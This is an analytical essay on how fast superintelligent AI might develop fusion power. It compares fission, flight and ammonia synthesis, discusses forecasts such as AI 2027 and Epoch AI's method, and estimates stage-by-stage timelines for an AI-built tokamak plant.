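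Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, claimed more boldly in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He has also argued that it could build molecular machines, citing living cells as evidence that such machines can exist.

Ajeya Cotra is a forecaster at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Epoch AI quotes her prediction that superhuman AIs would probably develop spacecraft that approach the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, "a year or two" after they begin inventing. She told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that there was a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the reasoning most plainly. It argues that humans would surely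 develop molecular nanotechnology and self-copying space probes within 500 years, because both are possible in theory, so AIs that worked a hundred times faster would need about five years.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known forecast that tells a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive. AIs overtake humans at all tasks during 2027, and in the more hopeful of the two endings, fusion power becomes commonplace in 2029. Fusion gets only half a sentence there, alongside robots, quantum computers and cures for many diseases. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the AIs' progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. The forecast's gap of about two years between superintelligence and widespread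 fusion power is more telling than its dates.

JS Denain and Anson Ho, who give only their own views in the essay for Epoch AI, divide such forecasts into two claims. The first, which they find plausible, is that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated AI research. The second is that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to technologies of this kind. They consider this an open question, and fusion research provides some evidence on it.

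### Fission, flight and fertiliser

Eddington proposed more than a century ago that fusion heats the stars, and nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Proof that a process is possible clearly does not determine when people will build a machine that uses it. But fusion is famous because it is late, and a single case chosen for its delays is weak evidence about technology in general.

Other technologies with a working example in nature took very different lengths of time.

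| Technology | Example in nature | First artificial version | First practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds, known since prehistory | 1903 | 1914 (scheduled airline) |
| Ammonia from nitrogen in the air | Bacteria in the roots of peas, identified in the 1880s | 1909 | 1913 |
| Fission reactor | A uranium deposit in Gabon, recognised in 1972 | 1942 | 1954 (electricity for a grid) |
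| Fusion power | The Sun, explained between 1920 and 1939 | 2022 (scientific gain above 1) | None yet |
| Machine that copies itself from raw materials | Living cells | None yet | None yet |

People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built a working airplane. Engineers, however, had run fission reactors for thirty years before French scientists found that one had formed naturally in Gabon about two billion years ago. An existence proof was neither necessary for a quick invention nor enough to produce one. These five cases are also hand-picked, but their timing varies so much that the natural example can have had little influence on when the invention came.

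The speed of fission is the best counterexample to fusion. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of it in Berlin in December 1938, and Fermi's reactor ran four years later. War and money helped, but the physics was also unusually convenient. A chain reaction sustains itself when *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, reaches 1. For a round pile of uranium and graphite with radius *R*,

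*k* = *k*∞ / (1 + π²*M*²/*R*²)

Here *k*∞ is the value in an endless pile, from which no neutron can leak, and *M*² expresses how far neutrons travel before a nucleus absorbs them. With *k*∞ at 1.05 and *M*² at 0.07 square metres, typical values for such piles, *k* reaches 1 at

*R* = π√(0.07 / 0.05) ≈ 3.7 metres

Fermi's reactor was a slightly flattened sphere, with a radius of about 3.9 metres horizontally and 3.1 metres vertically. His group could predict the size because it had first built about thirty smaller piles. None of them could sustain a chain reaction, but the group could work out *k*∞ from how the number of neutrons fell with distance from a source. Neutrons in a pile are so sparse that they almost never hit one another, only nuclei, so the same simple equation describes small and large piles. Tokamak designers had no such equation for turbulence in plasma.

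Cheap, small-scale tests also explain why the ammonia process was developed so quickly. Fritz Haber made ammonia in his laboratory in 1909, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory four years later. The process needed a cheap, durable catalyst, and by 1912 Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances in small parallel reactors. No theory of the time could have identified the best catalyst, so the team relied on these tests, whereas fusion laboratories have never been able to try thousands of tokamaks.

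Even the fission programme met a problem that its physicists had not allowed for. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting, because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. But cautious engineers had built 2,004 fuel channels where the physicists had asked for about 1,500, and loading fuel into the spare ones solved the problem.

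This comparison makes fusion a better guide to large, expensive inventions that would take years to test, such as a spacecraft for long journeys at near light speed, than to tiny ones that can be tested quickly. A laboratory might test millions of molecular machines in a day. If small tests predict how the machines behave in bulk, the ammonia process is a closer precedent for them than the tokamak.

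### How much of the work was thought

Good's argument treats design as purely intellectual work. Fusion designers, however, learned much of what they know from machines that already existed. A simple formula separates the two sources of progress:

time = *N* × (thinking + building + running)

*N* is the number of machines that engineers must build, one after another, until one succeeds. Suppose *N* is four, and each machine takes five years to design, five to build and five to run. The programme then lasts 60 years. An AI that designed each machine instantly but still needed four would cut this to 40 years. If it also needed only one machine, the programme would last 10 years.

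So the number of machines matters more than the speed of thought, though the fusion record contains evidence on both sides. Physicists could have predicted the kink instability from nineteenth-century physics before anyone built a pinch. Simulations eventually explained most of NIF's failure in 2012, so a better theorist might have saved several of the ten years that followed. Experiments on Wendelstein 7-X confirmed a prediction about ripple made three decades earlier. But nobody predicted the high-confinement mode, which doubled confinement times, and NIF's simulations succeeded only after X-ray images had shown which defects to include.

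Yudkowsky's apple example is about discovering laws, so it does not settle the matter. Fusion researchers already had the laws but could not work out their consequences for a turbulent plasma. They also lacked facts about particular objects, such as the scars that a thin membrane leaves on a capsule. A superintelligence would probably calculate the consequences much better, using cleverer approximations as well as faster computers. It would still need a measurement to know how rough a capsule is, though it might design a capsule that tolerates more roughness.

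Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, listed limits of this kind in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Experiments take time, data may be scarce, some systems are too complex to predict, people and laws slow things down, and nothing can break the laws of physics. His example was particle physics, where theorists lack data from larger accelerators and a superintelligence might not do much better except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. But Amodei expected intelligence to get around most of these limits eventually. He predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

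A hundredfold speed-up is much harder to defend outside software. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that AIs that speed up research by a factor of 100 would finish 5 to 10 years of research on AI algorithms in 18 to 37 days, including the time for experiments. This could be right for algorithms, since the experiments run on computers and a clever researcher can often replace a large experiment with a small one. But at the same speed-up, steel that needs three years in a neutron beam would have to be ready in eleven days. *The future will be weirder than that* applies the factor of 100 to 500 years of technology of every kind, as though developing it required only thinking.

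### Building, repair and permission

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that even brilliant AIs would change the physical world quickly. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Lee and Cotra about when AIs could maintain and expand their own factories, mines and power plants. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening in the next twenty. He once visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere without another technical breakthrough. Six years later they still had not, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits. Lee says a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying, however well it moves. The same is true of a fusion plant whose blanket needs constant repair.

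Lee also stresses tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but never write down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out unfamiliar tasks by reading and experimenting. Her first point does not help with a fusion plant, because no one has ever run one, so there is no experience to train on. Her second might help, because an AI that learned from each breakdown faster than a human crew would raise a plant's availability sooner, though it could not learn from breakdowns before they happened.

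Rules and institutions are another source of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a technique from building products on it and from the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Cotra disagrees about the AI industry, the part of the economy she cares about most. In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the industry's use of capable AIs by more than a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and eager for new tools. A D-T plant would face much heavier regulation because it contains kilograms of radioactive gas, and the French regulator has already halted work on ITER once.

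Governments can waive rules, however, and in an emergency they build fast. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the Second World War the American government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later the Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, official support and existing factories. The scenario assumes that superintelligences with the same advantages could convert factories in one year instead of three. Alexander is sceptical, though he can give only "vague heuristics" against it. He also suggests special economic zones, perhaps in a desert, where AIs could build without the normal rules.

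Willow Run is a good precedent for mass production but a poor one for invention, because the B-24 bomber it made had flown before Ford began the factory, so engineers knew that the design worked. No one has a proven fusion plant today. If someone did, a wartime effort might produce hundreds of copies within a few years.

### What a single rich inventor would change

Human fusion research was underfunded and scattered, and a superintelligence backed by a government or a giant company might have neither problem. *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025) supports the part of this objection about funding. Heninger, who worked in the fusion industry before turning to AI policy, says that a shortage of government money held fusion back. He wonders whether researchers would have received more if they had presented their work as a race against a rival, as the builders of the Moon rockets did.

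But Heninger also describes a field that shares its results freely. Companies and laboratories exchange simulation programs and measuring instruments, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems sells its superconducting tape to competitors. So after the secrecy ended in 1958, duplicated effort held the field back less than low budgets did. A single inventor would gain much less from combining what researchers know than from being able to build several machines at once.

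How much time engineers save by building machines in parallel depends on what they need to learn. If they built ten tokamaks of different shapes at once, they could find the best of the ten in the time it takes to build and test one. But they would have to guess the whole range of designs in advance, without using the results of the first to design the second. Large fusion machines have often needed changes that nobody thought of until an earlier machine had failed. More money could also buy more steel samples and neutron sources, but each sample would still take just as long to age.

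### Technologies that need not last, and energy without fusion

Many of the hardest problems in fusion arise because a power plant has to run for decades at a price people will pay. A weapon built to win a war doesn't have to meet those requirements, and the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb less than three years after President Truman ordered faster work on it. The problems with walls, fuel supply and repair times that delay fusion plants are therefore poor evidence that a dangerous weapon would also take a long time to develop. The bomb is more relevant than the power plant to forecasts of what a hostile AI could do.

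A superintelligence might also have no use for a fusion plant, because solar panels already collect energy from fusion in the sun. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, by Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, examines how fast a fully automated economy could make more panels. It bases the limit on the energy payback time, which is the time a power source needs to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

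Suppose that an economy spends all its power *P* on building more panels with payback time τ. Then

d*P*/d*t* = *P*/τ

and *P* doubles every 0.69τ, or about once a week for a ten-day payback. No supply of free labour or intelligence can make such panels multiply faster. Binder looks for the system with the shortest payback time that someone could plausibly build on Earth with known physical methods, and allows for decades of engineering advances. Epoch AI reports his result as a doubling time on the scale of weeks, and calls his work the only public example it knows of the kind of study it recommends.

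D-T fusion has a corresponding limit, set by tritium. The illustrative gigawatt plant burns 140 kilograms a year at full power. With a breeding ratio of 1.10 it would gain 14 kilograms. If its start-up stock were 9 kilograms, which is Abdou's higher figure adjusted for the plant's power, it would take

9 / 14 ≈ 0.64 years

or about eight months, to breed enough for a second plant. Faster fuel processing would shorten this to a few months, and fission reactors could supply some tritium as well. But even with unlimited workers, D-T plants that depended on one another for fuel would multiply more slowly than Binder's panels.

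His fastest figure is calculated for equipment that nobody has designed in detail. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the more cautious claim, based on standard data on American industry, that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with no further breakthroughs. It also estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks. *The industrial explosion* estimates a similar doubling time of a year for robot factories built with current physical technology, and expects doubling times of days or weeks only with nanotechnology. Forethought, the research organisation behind that argument, concedes in *The Industrial Explosion* that industrial growth would start later than the growth of intelligence and be slower.

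Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviewed Binder about the series. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, and the Sun likewise shows that fusion is possible without showing that a fusion power station is likely. Solar panels start from a much better position because factories already make them by the million, and people know what they cost and how long they last. An AI that wanted energy soon would have good reason to choose them, so the lateness of fusion need not limit its power supply.

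### Which comes first, fusion or general AI?

Some people have used fusion to argue that advanced AI must be far away. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares fusion with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. In its account, fusion scientists fully understand the physical laws, agree that a blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, nobody agrees on the rules, most experts think existing blueprints will fail at any size, and the largest projects cost tens of millions. The post concludes that fusion should arrive no later than AGI. It was written when ITER still aimed at 2035, and it gave fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by then.

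The premise about physical laws is true but proves little. Physicists knew the laws that govern a plasma before they built ZETA, but for decades they could not use them to predict how fast a tokamak would lose heat. One commenter pointed out that known laws do help to estimate how hard fusion is and to rule out hopeless designs, as the Lawson criteria did. But engineers can also succeed without a theory, as they did when they built steam engines for a century before anyone worked out the laws of thermodynamics. A technology with no theory may arrive before one whose theory is known if its builders can run many cheap trials, as software developers usually can.

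The claimed consensus conflates scientific gain with useful energy. A commenter objected that experts do not agree that tokamaks will provide useful energy. The post's author answered that about 99 per cent of people who had studied fusion would expect a tokamak to reach a scientific gain above 1. Both could be right, since a tokamak can pass a gain of 1 and still never produce electricity for sale.

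The budget comparison was doubtful at the time and is now out of date. A commenter noted that the post compared the whole cost of ITER with the cost of training a single AI model, when a fair comparison would have used all spending on AI hardware over a similar period. By 2025, Heninger judged that either field needed about $1 billion to build something impressive.

Past forecasts don't settle the question either. One commenter said that AI experts usually expect progress to be slower than it is, and another said that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed his mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Neither counted any forecasts. A third recalled Hitler's plan for a railway with tracks 3 metres apart. The railway required no new science but was never built, whereas people did reach the Moon and invent the smartphone. The example is strange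 but apt, because even a well-understood technology can fail if its customers prefer something else.

One commenter argued both sides. AGI might be easier than controlled fusion because, like a bomb, it might sustain itself without delicate control once achieved. It might be harder because fusion has happened in nature for 13.8 billion years, while intelligence has been seen only on the surface of the Earth. The comparison should rest on the size and energy needs of the natural examples, not on how common they are. The Sun shows that fusion works in an object 330,000 times as heavy as the Earth. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so it is evidence that general intelligence fits into a small object with a modest energy supply. The brain is therefore a more informative existence proof than the Sun, because it also bears on whether a machine of human scale is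 possible, though it doesn't show how to build one or when one will be built.

A comment on Heninger's essay adds another difference, which may matter more than the others. AI systems increasingly help to build better AI systems, while a working fusion plant wouldn't particularly help engineers design the next one, since they can get electricity from other sources.

### A fusion plant by Epoch's method

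Denain and Ho propose three steps for studying how hard a technology would be for advanced AIs to develop: define the technology concretely, state what the AIs can do and what equipment they have, and estimate how long the work would take or what it would cost. They compare this with exploratory engineering, in which people work out a plausible route to a technology that nobody can build yet. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. They acknowledge that they chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse.

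Lawson's 1955 report is one of the successes because its criteria were correct, but NIF did not pass a gain of 1 until 67 years later. Calculations like his are good for showing what a machine must do but bad for predicting when one will do it, as Denain and Ho partly acknowledge. Their third step still requires estimating a duration, so any answer depends heavily on guesses about construction and testing.

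The technology considered here is a D-T tokamak plant that sends 400 megawatts to the grid, breeds all the tritium it burns, and runs for at least half the hours in a year. The inventors are assumed to be a million AIs, each at least as good as the best human physicists and engineers and thinking 50 times as fast. Denain and Ho recommend starting from human-level ability, because anything such AIs could do, smarter ones could do too. The AIs have all existing fusion data, as much money as they can use, and quick permits, but they have to work with present-day factories, human builders and ordinary robots. The durations below are rough estimates made for this report, not published findings.

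| Stage | Fast case (years) | Slow case (years) | Mainly limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a test machine and the plant | 0.1 | 0.5 | Thought |
| Make the magnets and build the test machine | 1 | 3 | Building |
| Run the test machine and correct the design | 0.3 | 1.5 | Waiting |
| Build the plant, its blanket and its fuel system | 1.5 | 4 | Building |
| Start the plant and run it for a year | 1.2 | 2 | Waiting |
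| Total | 4.1 | 11 | |

The fast figure for the test machine assumes 2,000 pulses at 20 a day, or 100 days, whereas JET took fourteen years to reach its best result. The fast figure for building the plant is optimistic but has a precedent. Workers built the first Hanford reactor in about a year, although its graphite blocks and water pipes were far simpler than a tokamak with superconducting magnets.

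Thinking takes only 2 to 5 per cent of the total time, so AIs that reasoned another ten times faster would save a few months at most. If better robots halved the building times, the range would fall to between 2.9 and 7.5 years. If experiments on SPARC or another machine had already settled how the plasma behaves, the AIs could skip the test machine, and the plant would take 2.8 to 6.5 years.

These totals assume that the owners accept a wall of unknown lifetime and replace it when it fails. A more careful owner would first build a neutron source, which might take 1.5 to 4 years, then irradiate steel to between 20 and 50 displacements per atom (dpa), which takes 1.2 to 3.1 years, and examine the samples for another 0.3 to 1 year. The AIs could develop the plasma in the meantime, but construction of the plant would begin only after 3 to 8.1 years, and the total would rise to between 5.7 and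 14.1 years. Waiting, which intelligence can do least to shorten, would then make up a larger share of the total.

By this estimate a superintelligence would produce fusion power within about 3 to 14 years, much faster than humans, who have spent seventy years on it. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues is faster still, with fusion power becoming commonplace about two years after AIs surpass humans. That would require many plants, and growing from one plant to a thousand takes ten doublings, or more than six years if each plant needs eight months to breed tritium fuel for the next. Stocks of tritium made in advance would shorten that.

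The estimate could be too high or too low. The AIs might find a smaller fusion machine that they could rebuild every few weeks, and Mittasch's catalyst tests show how much that would help. Or the first test machine might perform worse than expected, as TFTR did. A second machine would add 1.3 to 4.5 years, far more than all the thinking time in the table.
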